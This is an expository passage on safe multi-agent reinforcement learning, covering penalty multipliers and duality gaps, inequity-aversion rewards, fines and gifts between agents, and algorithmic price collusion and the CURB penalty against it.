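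| Weight on cost | Limit 5: reward and cost | Limit 25: reward and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 2683 at 474 | 2550 at 400 |
| Fixed at 1, first set of runs | 1954 at 0.6 | 2282 at 2.7 |
| Fixed at 1, second set of runs | 1985 at 2.4 | 1905 at 1.2 |
| Multiplier, starting near 0 | 1974 at 18.2 | 2527 at 16.6 |
| Multiplier, starting at 1 | 2266 at 4.0 | 2605 at 19.1 |

Training with a fixed weight doesn't use the limit, so its results in the two columns differ only by chance. A fixed weight of 1 met the strict limit and earned as much reward as the multiplier that exceeded it. At the looser limit, the same weight kept costs lower than necessary and lost 10% to 25% of the reward. Starting the multiplier at 1 gave the best averages in both columns, though one of the three runs at each limit ended above it. A designer with a reasonable guess at the weight can therefore use it as the multiplier's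 starting value, which training then adjusts.

A badly guessed weight on casualties can be worse than no weight. In a StarCraft battle of eight soldiers against eight, agents with no weight on casualties lost 5.3 soldiers on average and won 63% of the time. With a weight of 1, they lost 1.75 and won 97%. With a weight of 5, they avoided combat and never won. They also had the highest possible cost, 8, because the cost includes surviving soldiers if the enemy is still alive at the end. One version of the multiplier, which reacts strongly whenever the cost exceeds the limit, failed in the same way because its weight passed 8 within the first 600 steps, before the agents had learned to fight.

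### Reading a curve of reward against cost

A curve of reward against cost shows how much an algorithm can earn at each level of harm. For the warehouse robots, the points are:

| Multiplier | Collisions | Reward from pushing past |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 180 |
| 2 | 40 | 160 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 55 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Preventing each further collision gives up more reward as collisions become rarer, from 1 point per collision between 60 and 40 collisions to 5.5 points between 10 and 0. The slope of the curve at any point equals the multiplier, so at a multiplier of 4, preventing one more collision loses about 4 points. A designer can use the final multiplier to judge a limit. If the multiplier is high, a slightly looser limit would bring in much more reward.

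Diddigi and colleagues' grid shows the same pattern. With one of their algorithms, loosening the limit from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the average overlap from 0.06 to 0.22 and shortened the average walk by 0.44 steps. Loosening it again to 0.5 raised the overlap to 0.41 but shortened the walk by only another 0.15 steps.

Comparing two algorithms at the same weight can mislead because they may end up at different levels of harm. Suppose a rival algorithm, also trained with a weight of 4, earns 70 points with 10 collisions. The robots in the table earn 100 with 20, so neither result is better on both counts. If reward and collisions are combined into one score, the ranking depends on the penalty per collision. The robots in the table win by 60 to 50 if each collision subtracts 2 points, but the rival wins by 30 to 20 if each subtracts 4. The curve allows a fair comparison at equal harm. With 10 collisions,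 the robots in the table earn only 55, so the rival is better at that level.

Another common rule, used by Tomilin and colleagues, is to rank algorithms by reward among those that meet the limit. This also discards information. On HalfCheetah, a third version of CA-MAMBA's multiplier earned 2271 at a cost of 5.2, exceeding the limit of 5, while the version that met the limit earned 1481 at 4.6. With three runs each, this small difference in cost could easily be chance. Tomilin and colleagues found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs, and they used ten. None of their seven safety algorithms was best on every task.

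Drawing a curve usually requires training the agents again for every weight. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid retraining by learning two predictions for each pair of agents, one of reward and one of collisions. The agents combine these only when choosing an action, using the multiplier to weight the collision term. In one example, action A has a predicted reward of 10 and a collision term of −5, while action B has 9 and −1. The agents choose A when the multiplier is below 0.25 and B when it is above 0.25.

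The agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without overlapping. The collision limit during training was zero, so the multiplier could only rise, up to a cap. After training, the researchers kept the network fixed, set the multiplier by hand and measured how many landmarks the agents covered.

| Multiplier | 3 agents: coverage | 3 agents: colliding pairs per 1,000 steps | 10 agents: coverage | 10 agents: colliding pairs per 1,000 steps |
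|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 5.5 | 27.1% | 122 |
| 0.2 | 46.2% | 3.7 | 27.6% | 107 |
| 0.5 | 38.1% | 4.2 | 24.7% | 82 |
| 1 | 17.5% | 3.4 | 21.8% | 53 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 3.0 | 12.2% | 34 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 1.7 | 1.9% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 2.2 | 0.5% | 16 |

With three agents, a multiplier of 0.2 removes a third of the collisions and hardly affects coverage. Raising it to 1 removes few more collisions and lowers coverage by 29 percentage points. With ten agents, a multiplier of 1 removes more than half the collisions and preserves four-fifths of the coverage. Testing only at 1 would make the method look poor for small teams and good for large ones.

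Some multipliers give both less coverage and more collisions than others. With three agents, 0.5 does worse than 0.2 on both measures, and 10 does worse than 5. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues suggest that very high multipliers make agents dodge erratically and run into each other. The collision predictions also assume that agents will pursue only coverage after the current step, an assumption that becomes less accurate as the multiplier grows.

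Amaya-Corredor and colleagues conclude that their curve beats every rival at all team sizes, but their figures for ten agents do not fully support this. MAPPO-Lagrangian averaged 12.6% coverage with 25 colliding pairs per 1,000 steps, slightly better on both counts than the graph method at a multiplier of 2. That average comes from two runs with very different coverage, so it is weak evidence for or against the conclusion. The comparison also includes only one point per trained rival model, so it does not show how good the rivals' own curves would have been.

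## Why a single penalty weight can fail with several agents

Multiplier methods search for a single weight on cost. With a single agent, some weight always gives the right total score, although the policy trained with it may still break the limit. With several agents that act independently, there may be no weight that makes their best safe behaviour score highest.

### What holds for a single agent

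Let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's expected reward, $C(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the cost limit. For a weight $\lambda$, the highest penalised score is

$$D(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\,\big[V(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d)\big]$$

A policy within the limit has $C(\pi) \le d$, so its penalised score is at least its reward. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore at least the best reward that any policy within the limit can earn. The dual value is the lowest $D(\lambda)$ over all weights, and the duality gap is the dual value minus that best reward.

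For the warehouse robots in the previous section, with a limit of 20 collisions, $D$ is 180 at a weight of 0, 120 at 2, 100 at 4 and 105 at 5. The lowest value, 100, equals what the robots earn within the limit, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that a single agent's gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the cost limit. The proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs. Reward and cost add up over these shares, so the third policy earns the average reward at the average cost. The curve of best reward against cost limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. With neural networks, the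 gap may not be exactly zero, but it shrinks as the network can represent policies more precisely.

### The right weight can still give the wrong policy

A zero gap means the best weight gives the right score, but several policies may share that score. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task.

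The agent now receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and, for each step at a site, a reward equal to that site's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the sites. If either weight is above 1, it stays at the site with the higher weight forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, including the correct one, so training does not favour it.

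Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this with state augmentation, which makes the multipliers an extra input to the policy. The agent trains on many sampled multiplier values and learns what to do at each. It keeps updating the multipliers after deployment, so each one reflects how far the agent has fallen behind at a site. When a multiplier rises high enough, the agent goes to that site to catch up.

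The long-run averages then provably meet every requirement, and the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the multipliers' step size. In a larger test with four regions, which required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met the requirements. The guarantee applies only while the updates continue, because if they stop, the agent may stay in one region permanently.

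Ordinary multiplier training also switches between policies, but more slowly, because the agent has to relearn its behaviour each time. In one run of the simple task, a multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 updates, but the policy did not change until about 390,000.

### Two robots carrying a crate

With two agents, the score itself can be wrong. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove this with a one-step game. To make their numbers concrete, imagine two robots carrying a crate, each of which can walk or run. They receive a shared reward:

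| | Robot 2 walks | Robot 2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 walks | 3 | 2 |
| Robot 1 runs | 2 | 4, with a cost of 1 |

The average cost may not exceed 1/2. Let the robots run with probabilities $a$ and $b$, each deciding independently. Their expected reward is

$$3(1-a)(1-b) + 2a(1-b) + 2(1-a)b + 4ab = 3 - a - b + 3ab$$

and their expected cost is $ab$. For any given cost, the reward is highest when $a + b$ is smallest, which means $a = b$. The best safe choice is $a = b = \sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, with a reward of about 3.09. (The article also gives this optimum as 3 in one place, but 3.09 is correct.) The robots gain little over always walking, which earns 3, because they move at different speeds 41% of the time.

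A training program that uses a weight $\lambda$ maximises the reward minus $\lambda(ab - 1/2)$. If one robot's behaviour is fixed, this score changes in a straight line with the other robot's probability of running, so the maximum always includes a case where neither robot randomises. The scores are:

| Weight | Both always walk | Both always run | Each runs 71% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | **4** | 3.09 |
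| 0.5 | 3.25 | **3.75** | 3.09 |
| 1 | **3.5** | **3.5** | 3.09 |
| 1.5 | **3.75** | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| 2 | **4** | 3 | 3.09 |

With a penalty weight below 1 the robots always run, which breaks the limit, and above 1 they always walk. At exactly 1 these two policies tie at 3.5, which is the dual value, so the duality gap is about 0.41. Unlike the correct policy in the monitoring task, the best safe policy here is not one of the tied policies.

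A penalty weight of about 1.59 makes running 71% of the time a Nash equilibrium, but an unstable one. If one robot runs slightly more often, the other does best to run every time, and if the first runs slightly less often, the other does best to walk.

### What a shared coin flip adds

Suppose both robots see the same coin flip, and both walk on heads and run on tails. They always move at the same speed, so they earn 3.5, the full dual value, at an average cost of 1/2, which is within the limit. If each robot flips its own coin, their speeds differ half the time and they earn only 2.75. The single-agent proof fails because the average of two joint policies may require the agents to coordinate their random choices, which independent agents cannot do.

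Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this explains the whole gap for teams with a shared reward. Once the weight is fixed, the team faces an ordinary problem with no limits, and such a problem always has a best policy that uses no randomness. Agents can follow that policy independently, so the dual value is the same whether or not they can coordinate. For agents that can coordinate, it equals the best safe reward, because the team acts like a single agent. The gap is therefore the extra reward that coordinated random choices would bring. Chen, Huang and Zhou also prove that a multiplier method's excess cost, multiplied by the largest weight allowed, eventually falls to at most twice the gap.

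Agents can sometimes coordinate without flipping a coin. If the robots carry two crates and the total cost across both crates is limited to 1, they can agree to run with the first and walk with the second, for an average reward of 3.5 and an average cost of 1/2. They can also coordinate through a multiplier that both can read. If it starts at 0.95 with a step size of 0.2, the robots run, which raises it to 1.05, and then walk, which returns it to 0.95. The average reward and cost are the same as before, as long as the updates continue.

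### Theorems that conflict with the example

Some published theorems appear to rule out such a gap. Khan and Subramanian (2023) state in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* that the gap is zero for teams whose members may observe different things, and they repeat the result in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023). Both articles explicitly require each agent to randomise independently, so a shared coin does not explain the result.

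The crate game, played once, meets all the theorem's conditions. Each robot has two actions, rewards and costs are bounded, and walking keeps the cost below the limit. Its gap is 0.41, so the theorem is false as stated. The proof wrongly treats the average of two independent joint policies as another independent policy. In the crate game, the average of always walking and always running is the shared coin flip, which is not an independent policy. The proof does work if the agents may share a random draw before they start.

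Feng, Dorothy and Fu also state in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* that the gap is zero if each agent can keep the team's cost below the limit by a fixed margin whatever the others do. Either robot can do this by walking, so the crate game contradicts this theorem too. Their algorithm picks a joint policy at random from those it produced during training, so the robots share the draw. It can therefore meet the limit on average across draws, but robots that draw a policy of always running and keep it will exceed the limit with every crate.

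The trained policy would still need checking even if the gap were closed. When Alatur and colleagues raise the reward for moving at different speeds from 2 to 3, independent robots can earn 3.5 within the limit, so the gap is zero. But at a penalty weight of 1, every policy scores the same, including always running. Khan and Subramanian likewise warn that a policy found at the best weight may break the limits.

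### Improving one agent at a time

Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids a common weight for the whole team:

1. Start with a joint policy that meets the limit.
2. For each agent, hold the others' policies fixed and find its best policy that keeps the team within the limit.
3. Let the agent with the largest gain switch to its new policy.
4. Repeat until no agent can gain more than a small amount.

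Only one agent learns in step 2, so Paternain and colleagues' theorem applies and a multiplier method is suitable. The joint policy stays within the limit after every switch.

The algorithm is designed for Markov potential games. In these games, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, a single function of the joint policy changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. This function differs from the state potentials used in reward shaping. These games include teams with a shared reward and some games in which agents have separate rewards. Each switch raises the function, which cannot rise forever, so the process must stop. With $n$ agents, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, it needs at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds to reach a policy from which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ within the limit. For two agents, six steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 240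 rounds.

The agents need a safe starting policy and must take turns. The method used in step 2 must also never return a policy that exceeds the limit even slightly, or the team could get stuck above it. If the agents don't know how the environment works, the guarantee requires a lot of experience. With a simulator that can start from any state, the bound on the number of samples grows as $H^8/\varepsilon^3$, so doubling the episode length $H$ multiplies it by 256. If the agents must explore safely without such a simulator, the bound grows as $H^{10}/\varepsilon^5$, and each agent must always have a policy that stays strictly below the limit.

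In a test on a 4 × 4 grid, two agents had to reach a target with at most 0.1 expected collisions. The algorithm found policies under which they collided once in 10% of episodes, while one solution to the weighted problem had them collide in every episode. In another test, eight agents earned more by choosing the same action as others, but incurred a cost if more than four chose the same action in an unsafe state. They learned to split evenly between the two most rewarding actions.

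The algorithm finds a policy that is a Nash equilibrium within the limit, but not necessarily the best one. If both robots start by walking, neither can gain by running alone, so the algorithm stops at a reward of 3. If both start by running half the time, one switches to running every time, and the team again ends up with 3. The robots would have to start close to the right probabilities to reach 3.09.

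Taking turns may also be impractical for large groups. *Independent Learning In Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) proposes a method in which each agent learns independently, using a shared state and its own actions and rewards.

### When multiplier methods still work

The size of the gap depends on the limit. In the crate game, it is largest for intermediate limits and disappears at both ends:

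| Limit on average cost | Best reward, independent robots | Best reward, shared coin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3.09 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 3.52 | 3.75 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

More generally, a fixed weight is better suited to a cost limit of zero. The agents must then avoid every action that could incur a cost, and a team that shares a reward and sees the whole state can do this optimally without randomising. If the game also has finitely many states and actions, a large enough fixed weight makes a safe policy the best one. Such a weight can still make learning harder, as with the StarCraft agents that avoided combat.

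Multiplier methods also work when agents can stay safe by settling into fixed roles, such as always taking separate routes. This may be why these methods often satisfied their constraints in the previous section's experiments, even though no theorem guaranteed it. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024) acknowledge in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* that the duality gap may not be zero, but they use multipliers anyway because agents can estimate them from local information. They then analyse how far the result may be from the optimum.

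Methods without multipliers can also fail. Chen and colleagues tested one that improves whichever safety requirement the team is violating, and improves the reward only when there are no significant violations. In one small game, it came close to the optimum, while the multiplier method never produced a safe policy. In another, it never became safe from certain starting points, although the multiplier method found the best policy in its first round.

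A designer who uses a multiplier should therefore test the policy as the agents will use it. If the multiplier stops changing when training ends, the designer has to measure the cost with the multiplier frozen. In the crate game, the average cost during training could be exactly 1/2 even though the robots run every time under the final policy.

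## Rewards and fines tied to what happens to others

Action penalties and cost limits require the designer to list the harmful acts. A designer can avoid this by making each agent's reward depend on how the other agents are doing, or by letting agents fine and pay one another. These methods have produced cooperation in simple games. They can also waste much of what the group produces, let some agents live off others, and help a group cooperate against outsiders.

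### Penalties for being behind and for being ahead

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula for people's dislike of unequal outcomes, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it to learning agents. In a one-step game with $N$ agents, agent $i$ learns from

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty an agent receives for being behind others, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the two penalties to envy and guilt.

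Take the apple game in which both agents earn 3 if they hold back and 1 if they grab, while a lone grabber earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. The formula changes only the unequal outcomes:

| | Other holds back | Other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −5α |
| Grab | 5 − 5β | 1 |

When $\beta$ is above 0.4, holding back becomes the best reply to an agent that holds back. Grabbing is still the best reply to an agent that grabs, because holding back alone never earns more than 0. The dilemma has become a coordination problem with a good equilibrium, where both agents hold back, and a bad one, where both grab.

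An agent will choose restraint only if it expects its partner to do so often enough. The weights determine how often that is:

| β | α | Partner must hold back more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% of the time |
| 0.5 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 98% |

Guilt makes the good equilibrium easier to reach. Envy makes it harder, at least in a game where agents cannot punish each other.

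In longer games agents collect rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

$$e_j^t = \kappa\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

The factor $\kappa$ is below 1. If it is 0.95, an agent that eats an apple at every step builds up a total of 20. When the others eat nothing, a guilt weight of 0.05 subtracts 1 per step, which cancels the value of the apple. A weight far too small for the one-step game can therefore be large enough in a long one.

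### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup, where an agent has to clean the river, and in Harvest, where agents have to leave apples to regrow. The best weights were $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

In Cleanup, the guilt term led two agents in groups of five to clean consistently, and the collective return was high. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because this makes apples grow for the others. Envy did not help. A fine may deter an agent from staying in the field, but it doesn't make cleaning any more rewarding.

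In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Leaving an apple uneaten may or may not benefit others, depending on where the remaining apples are, so the guilt term is a noisy signal for restraint. Envy worked much better, because agents in this version can give up 1 unit of reward to fine a rival 50. With $\alpha = 5$ and four other agents, a single rival who is 10 apples ahead lowers an envious agent's reward by 12.5 at every step, so giving up 1 to erase that lead is worthwhile. Agents that eat too fast get ahead, so envious agents fine them while they are overharvesting. One envious agent in a group of five was enough to keep the apples growing.

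Delaying the guilt term in Cleanup or the envy term in Harvest removed the benefit. Both terms seem to work partly by penalising an agent long before damage to the shared resource reduces its own harvest.

Envy also reduced the group's total reward. Each fine subtracted 51, the value of 51 apples, and the Harvest groups lost a large part of their gains this way. In a separate two-player test, an agent that started with half as many apples as its neighbour could press a button to destroy the neighbour's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it even though it gained them no apples.

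A guilt term wastes less, but it worked only when a large share of the group had it, because selfish agents can exploit those that hold back.

Both terms also require every agent to know what the others earn. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) proposes a version that avoids this. Equal rewards may be the wrong aim when agents differ in ability. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tested inequity aversion among unequal agents and found that variants based on fairness and local information raised returns and made the resource last longer. With those variants, all types of agent spent similar amounts of time knocked out of the game.

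### Apples that lose value after a good run

In *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018) adjust an agent's rewards using only its own recent rewards. They multiply each new reward by a factor that falls as the agent's total $I$ over the last few steps rises. One such factor is $e^{-I/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how quickly rewards lose value. With $\tau = 3$, an apple is worth 1 to an agent that has eaten none recently, 0.72 after one apple and 0.37 after three. The researchers preferred a simpler rule that gives the full reward up to a threshold and nothing beyond it.

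The experiment used a 5 × 5 grid where a strong agent makes two moves for every move of a weak one. With diminishing rewards, the weak agent collected more apples and the strong one still stayed ahead. However, the total number of apples collected tended to fall. A new apple appeared only after an agent had eaten the old one, so production was lost when the strong agent ignored an apple that the weak one could not reach in time.

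Sun and colleagues measured equality by entropy, which for two agents is 0 if one takes everything and 1 if they share equally. Suppose a strong agent takes 9 apples and a weak one takes 1, so the entropy is 0.47. If shaping changes this to 5 and 3, entropy doubles to 0.95, but the group collects two fewer apples. Entropy would be 1 even if each agent took only one apple, so a designer has to look at the total as well.

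The method also protects weak agents least when apples are scarce, which is when they most need protection. In those conditions, the strong agent rarely ate enough for its rewards to shrink, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a game like Harvest, where uneaten apples help new ones grow, eating less might raise the total instead of lowering it, but Sun and colleagues did not test such a game.

### Fines that the punisher keeps

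Policing usually lowers the reward of the agent that does it, so each agent does better by leaving it to others. This creates a second social dilemma. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien solve it in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* by giving the fine to the agent that imposes it.

At each step, the program pairs the agents at random. Each agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and names an action to fine. If its partner took that action, the fine moves from the partner's reward to the agent's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation earns 1 each, mutual defection earns 0, and a lone defector earns 1.5 while its partner loses 0.5, a fine of 2 led to full cooperation after about 500 steps.

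The rule has a flaw, because agents can also fine cooperation. Working out the best reply to each choice shows the consequence:

| Partner's choice | Best reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, fine defection | Cooperate, fine cooperation | 3 |
| Cooperate, fine cooperation | Defect, fine cooperation | 3.5 |
| Defect, fine cooperation | Defect, fine defection | 2 |
| Defect, fine defection | Cooperate, fine defection | 1.5 |

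The agents' best responses form a cycle. In the only equilibrium, agents choose at random and cooperate just half the time. Schmid and colleagues also found such a cycle, and suggest that cooperation lasted because the agents explored less as training went on. If so, agents that kept learning might not stay cooperative.

The researchers then tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a game where each contribution costs 1 and the group shares twice the total contributed. Without fines, cooperation was low and unstable. With fines of up to 300, more than 90% of agents cooperated.

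Extortion was common despite that rate. With 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 agents cooperated and fined defection, about 10 cooperated and fined cooperation, and 4 defected and fined cooperation. An agent that cooperates and fines defection therefore meets one of the 14 that fine cooperation in about 22% of steps. It loses an average of 36 per step to their fines, while its net gain from the shared contributions is less than 0.9. These losses can't be detected from the group's total reward, because each fine one agent pays goes to another.

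Allowing fines only for defection would make mutual cooperation stable in the two-player game. But the program would then need a reliable way to recognise defection, as it would for any ordinary penalty.

### Gifts that taught agents to shoot

Agents can also reward each other. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) gave ten agents in Harvest a second beam that splits a gift of 1 reward among the agents in range. It compared three sources for the gift: the giver's own reward, a fixed budget of 40 per episode, and a budget that grew by 1 for every two apples the giver ate.

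Without gifts, the usual collapse lasted from about episode 1,500 to 3,500. Gifts from either kind of budget made no difference. When agents gave from their own reward, the group avoided the collapse and reached its best harvest nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

The main reason was probably better aim rather than generosity. Agents choose many actions at random early in training, so they sometimes gave gifts by accident, and they lost a point each time if anybody was in range. They could prevent this by first knocking the other agents out of the game. Lupu and Precup believe that this taught the agents to aim long before they needed to protect the apples. During most of the period when the other groups were collapsing, these agents fired only about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, yet they kept more rivals out of the game for much of that time.

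Gifts may have encouraged some restraint too. In tests of policies from the middle of training, with both beams switched off, agents whose gifts came out of their own rewards left more apples to regrow than the others. But they eventually became greedy, and gifts died out under all three rules. An agent does best by accepting gifts and giving none, and these agents could not single out those that never gave because they could not tell one another apart.

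### Paying others to do the work

A gift changes what the recipient learns, so the giver benefits only in later episodes. Ordinary learning credits an action with rewards from the same episode and misses this. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed a method called LIO that takes the delay into account:

1. The agents play an episode, and each updates its policy using its own rewards plus the gifts it received.
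2. They play again with their new policies.
3. Each giver adjusts its gifts to increase its own reward from the environment in that second episode, minus a charge for the gifts.

In the Escape Room, a game for two agents, one has to take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door and receive a reward of 10. Independent learners never learned to do this. LIO agents came close to the maximum total reward of 9. In a small two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined harvest was close to that of agents under central control.

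The Cleanup result is weaker evidence than it seems, because *D3C* (2020) reports that a standard learning algorithm without gifts also did well in this simplified version. The paper also criticises the method for requiring givers to have access to the other agents' policies and returns. Yang and colleagues did test a variant that estimates the others' policies from their behaviour, and it succeeded in the Escape Room, but more slowly.

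A giver that cares only about its own reward has no reason to keep paying once the recipient has formed a habit. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent defected and paid its partner to cooperate. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measures such exploitation by how much more an agent would have earned as an independent learner:

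$$e_i = \max(0,\; G_i^{\text{independent}} - G_i^{\text{with gifts}})$$

Chelărescu lowered the reward for leaving the Escape Room from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners then stayed where they were and earned 0. With LIO, one agent left the room and kept the reward, while its partner continued pulling the lever at a loss after the payments stopped.

Chelărescu then let agents refuse gifts. This ended the exploitation, but it also ended the cooperation, and both agents stayed put. The test was hard. Pulling the lever costs 1 and leaving earns 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 makes both agents better off, compared with any payment between 1 and 10 in the original game. Givers also lost the value of gifts that their partners refused, which made giving riskier. And a worker that no longer receives gifts has nothing to refuse, so it needs to stop working instead.

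An agent that gives rewards to others sometimes ends up much worse off than if it had learned independently. In Chelărescu's run of Cleanup, the cleaner finished with a return of 100 and the agent that gave it rewards finished with −60, while independent learners had returns of 5 each. The pair's total still rose from 10 to 40. Letting agents refuse gifts does not protect an agent that gives too much.

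### Cooperation at the customers' expense

All these methods count the gains and losses of the agents in the game, which works well if nobody else is affected. In *Spatial Influence-aware Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Transportation System*, Bao and Liu (2019) trained traffic lights at nine junctions and penalised each for the queues at its own junction and at neighbouring ones. The more weight they gave to neighbouring queues, the better traffic flowed across the whole network.

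The same idea backfires when the agents are competing sellers. Restraint in the apple game then corresponds to a high price and grabbing to a low one. If customers gain 8 when both prices are low and 2 when both are high, high prices raise the sellers' total from 2 to 6 but lower the combined total for sellers and customers from 10 to 8. A guilt weight above 0.4 would make high prices stable by penalising the seller that undercuts its rival. Sharing profits could also make them stable.

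Sellers can reach high prices without such help. Calvano and colleagues (2020) built the standard test, a simulated market in which two sellers choose among 15 prices after seeing both prices from the previous period. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in this market. The pairs averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

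Such prices also arise with more sellers and more advanced algorithms. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), groups of three and five sellers learned to act together as a monopolist. In one pattern, two of three sellers set prices too high to sell anything while the third sold at a profitable price. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) found collusion between sellers with limited stock, such as airline seats.

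Collusion may be fragile when sellers set up their algorithms differently. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) found that sellers with different learning settings struggled to reach prices that were profitable for all. But high prices returned when a seller also learned to model its rivals and exploit regularities in their pricing. This requires no agreement, and the rivals have little reason to object because their profits rise too.

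### Do the sellers punish undercutting?

Calvano and colleagues concluded that their sellers had learned to punish each other. When they forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, its rival cut its price too, and then both returned to high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same pattern in 98% of their pairs, then stopped the learning and examined the policies more closely.

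A forced price rise set off the same response. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the policies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from any starting point. A return to high prices after a price cut is therefore weak evidence of punishment. The response also would not have deterred a clever rival. The one-period cut that Calvano and colleagues tested was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible departure from the pattern raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average, and the sellers kept prices high because they had never found it.

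The high prices also depended on which sellers were paired. When the researchers matched sellers from different training runs, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Regularly changing a seller's rivals may work less well if the sellers keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues rematched sellers that could still learn, the sellers' extra profits fell at first and then partly recovered.

Some pricing algorithms do punish deviations from collusion. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on whether people hand over pricing decisions, used a trained algorithm that punishes deviations enough to make collusion worthwhile. The paper notes that a firm could also program such a rule directly.

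### A penalty on reacting to a rival

CURB, the penalty on retaliation designed by Sivachandran and Paleja, changes seller $j$'s reward to

$$r_j - \lambda\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|\pi_j(a \mid \text{rival undercut}) - \pi_j(a \mid \text{rival did not})\right|$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight and the sum runs over all possible prices. Suppose a seller charges the high price 90% of the time after its rival did so, but only 20% of the time after being undercut. The difference is 0.7, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the seller loses 0.14 per period. In the standard market, full collusion adds only about 0.11 to each seller's profit per period. With $\lambda = 0.05$ the penalty would be 0.035, and in the experiments that weight had little effect.

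The penalty misses two sellers that always charge the monopoly price, because they never react to each other. CURB therefore also trains each seller on made-up experiences in which it undercuts its rival and goes unpunished. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly and the made-up experiences alone had almost no effect, but together they nearly eliminated it.

Sivachandran and Paleja compared CURB with rules for a sales platform that gives prominence to sellers with low prices. They trained sellers under each platform rule and then tested them in the ordinary market. Their index measures profit, with 0 for competition and 1 for full collusion:

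| Training | First seller's price | Second seller's price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 | 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Platform favours low prices | 1.45 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Platform also considers past prices | 1.52 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, weight 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.003 |

The index makes the simpler platform rule look better than it was, because the second seller still charged far more than the competitive price. CURB also worked with sellers that used neural networks and with three sellers, though with three it needed a weight of 0.5.

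Their theorem does not explain this success, because it covers only two sellers and requires a weight larger than the range of possible profits. That range is about 0.33 in this market, yet a weight of 0.2 was enough. The findings of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also cast doubt on the premise that punishment keeps prices high. CURB may instead work because it penalises any reaction to a rival's price, including the automatic return to high prices, and because sellers learn from the made-up experiences that undercutting is profitable.

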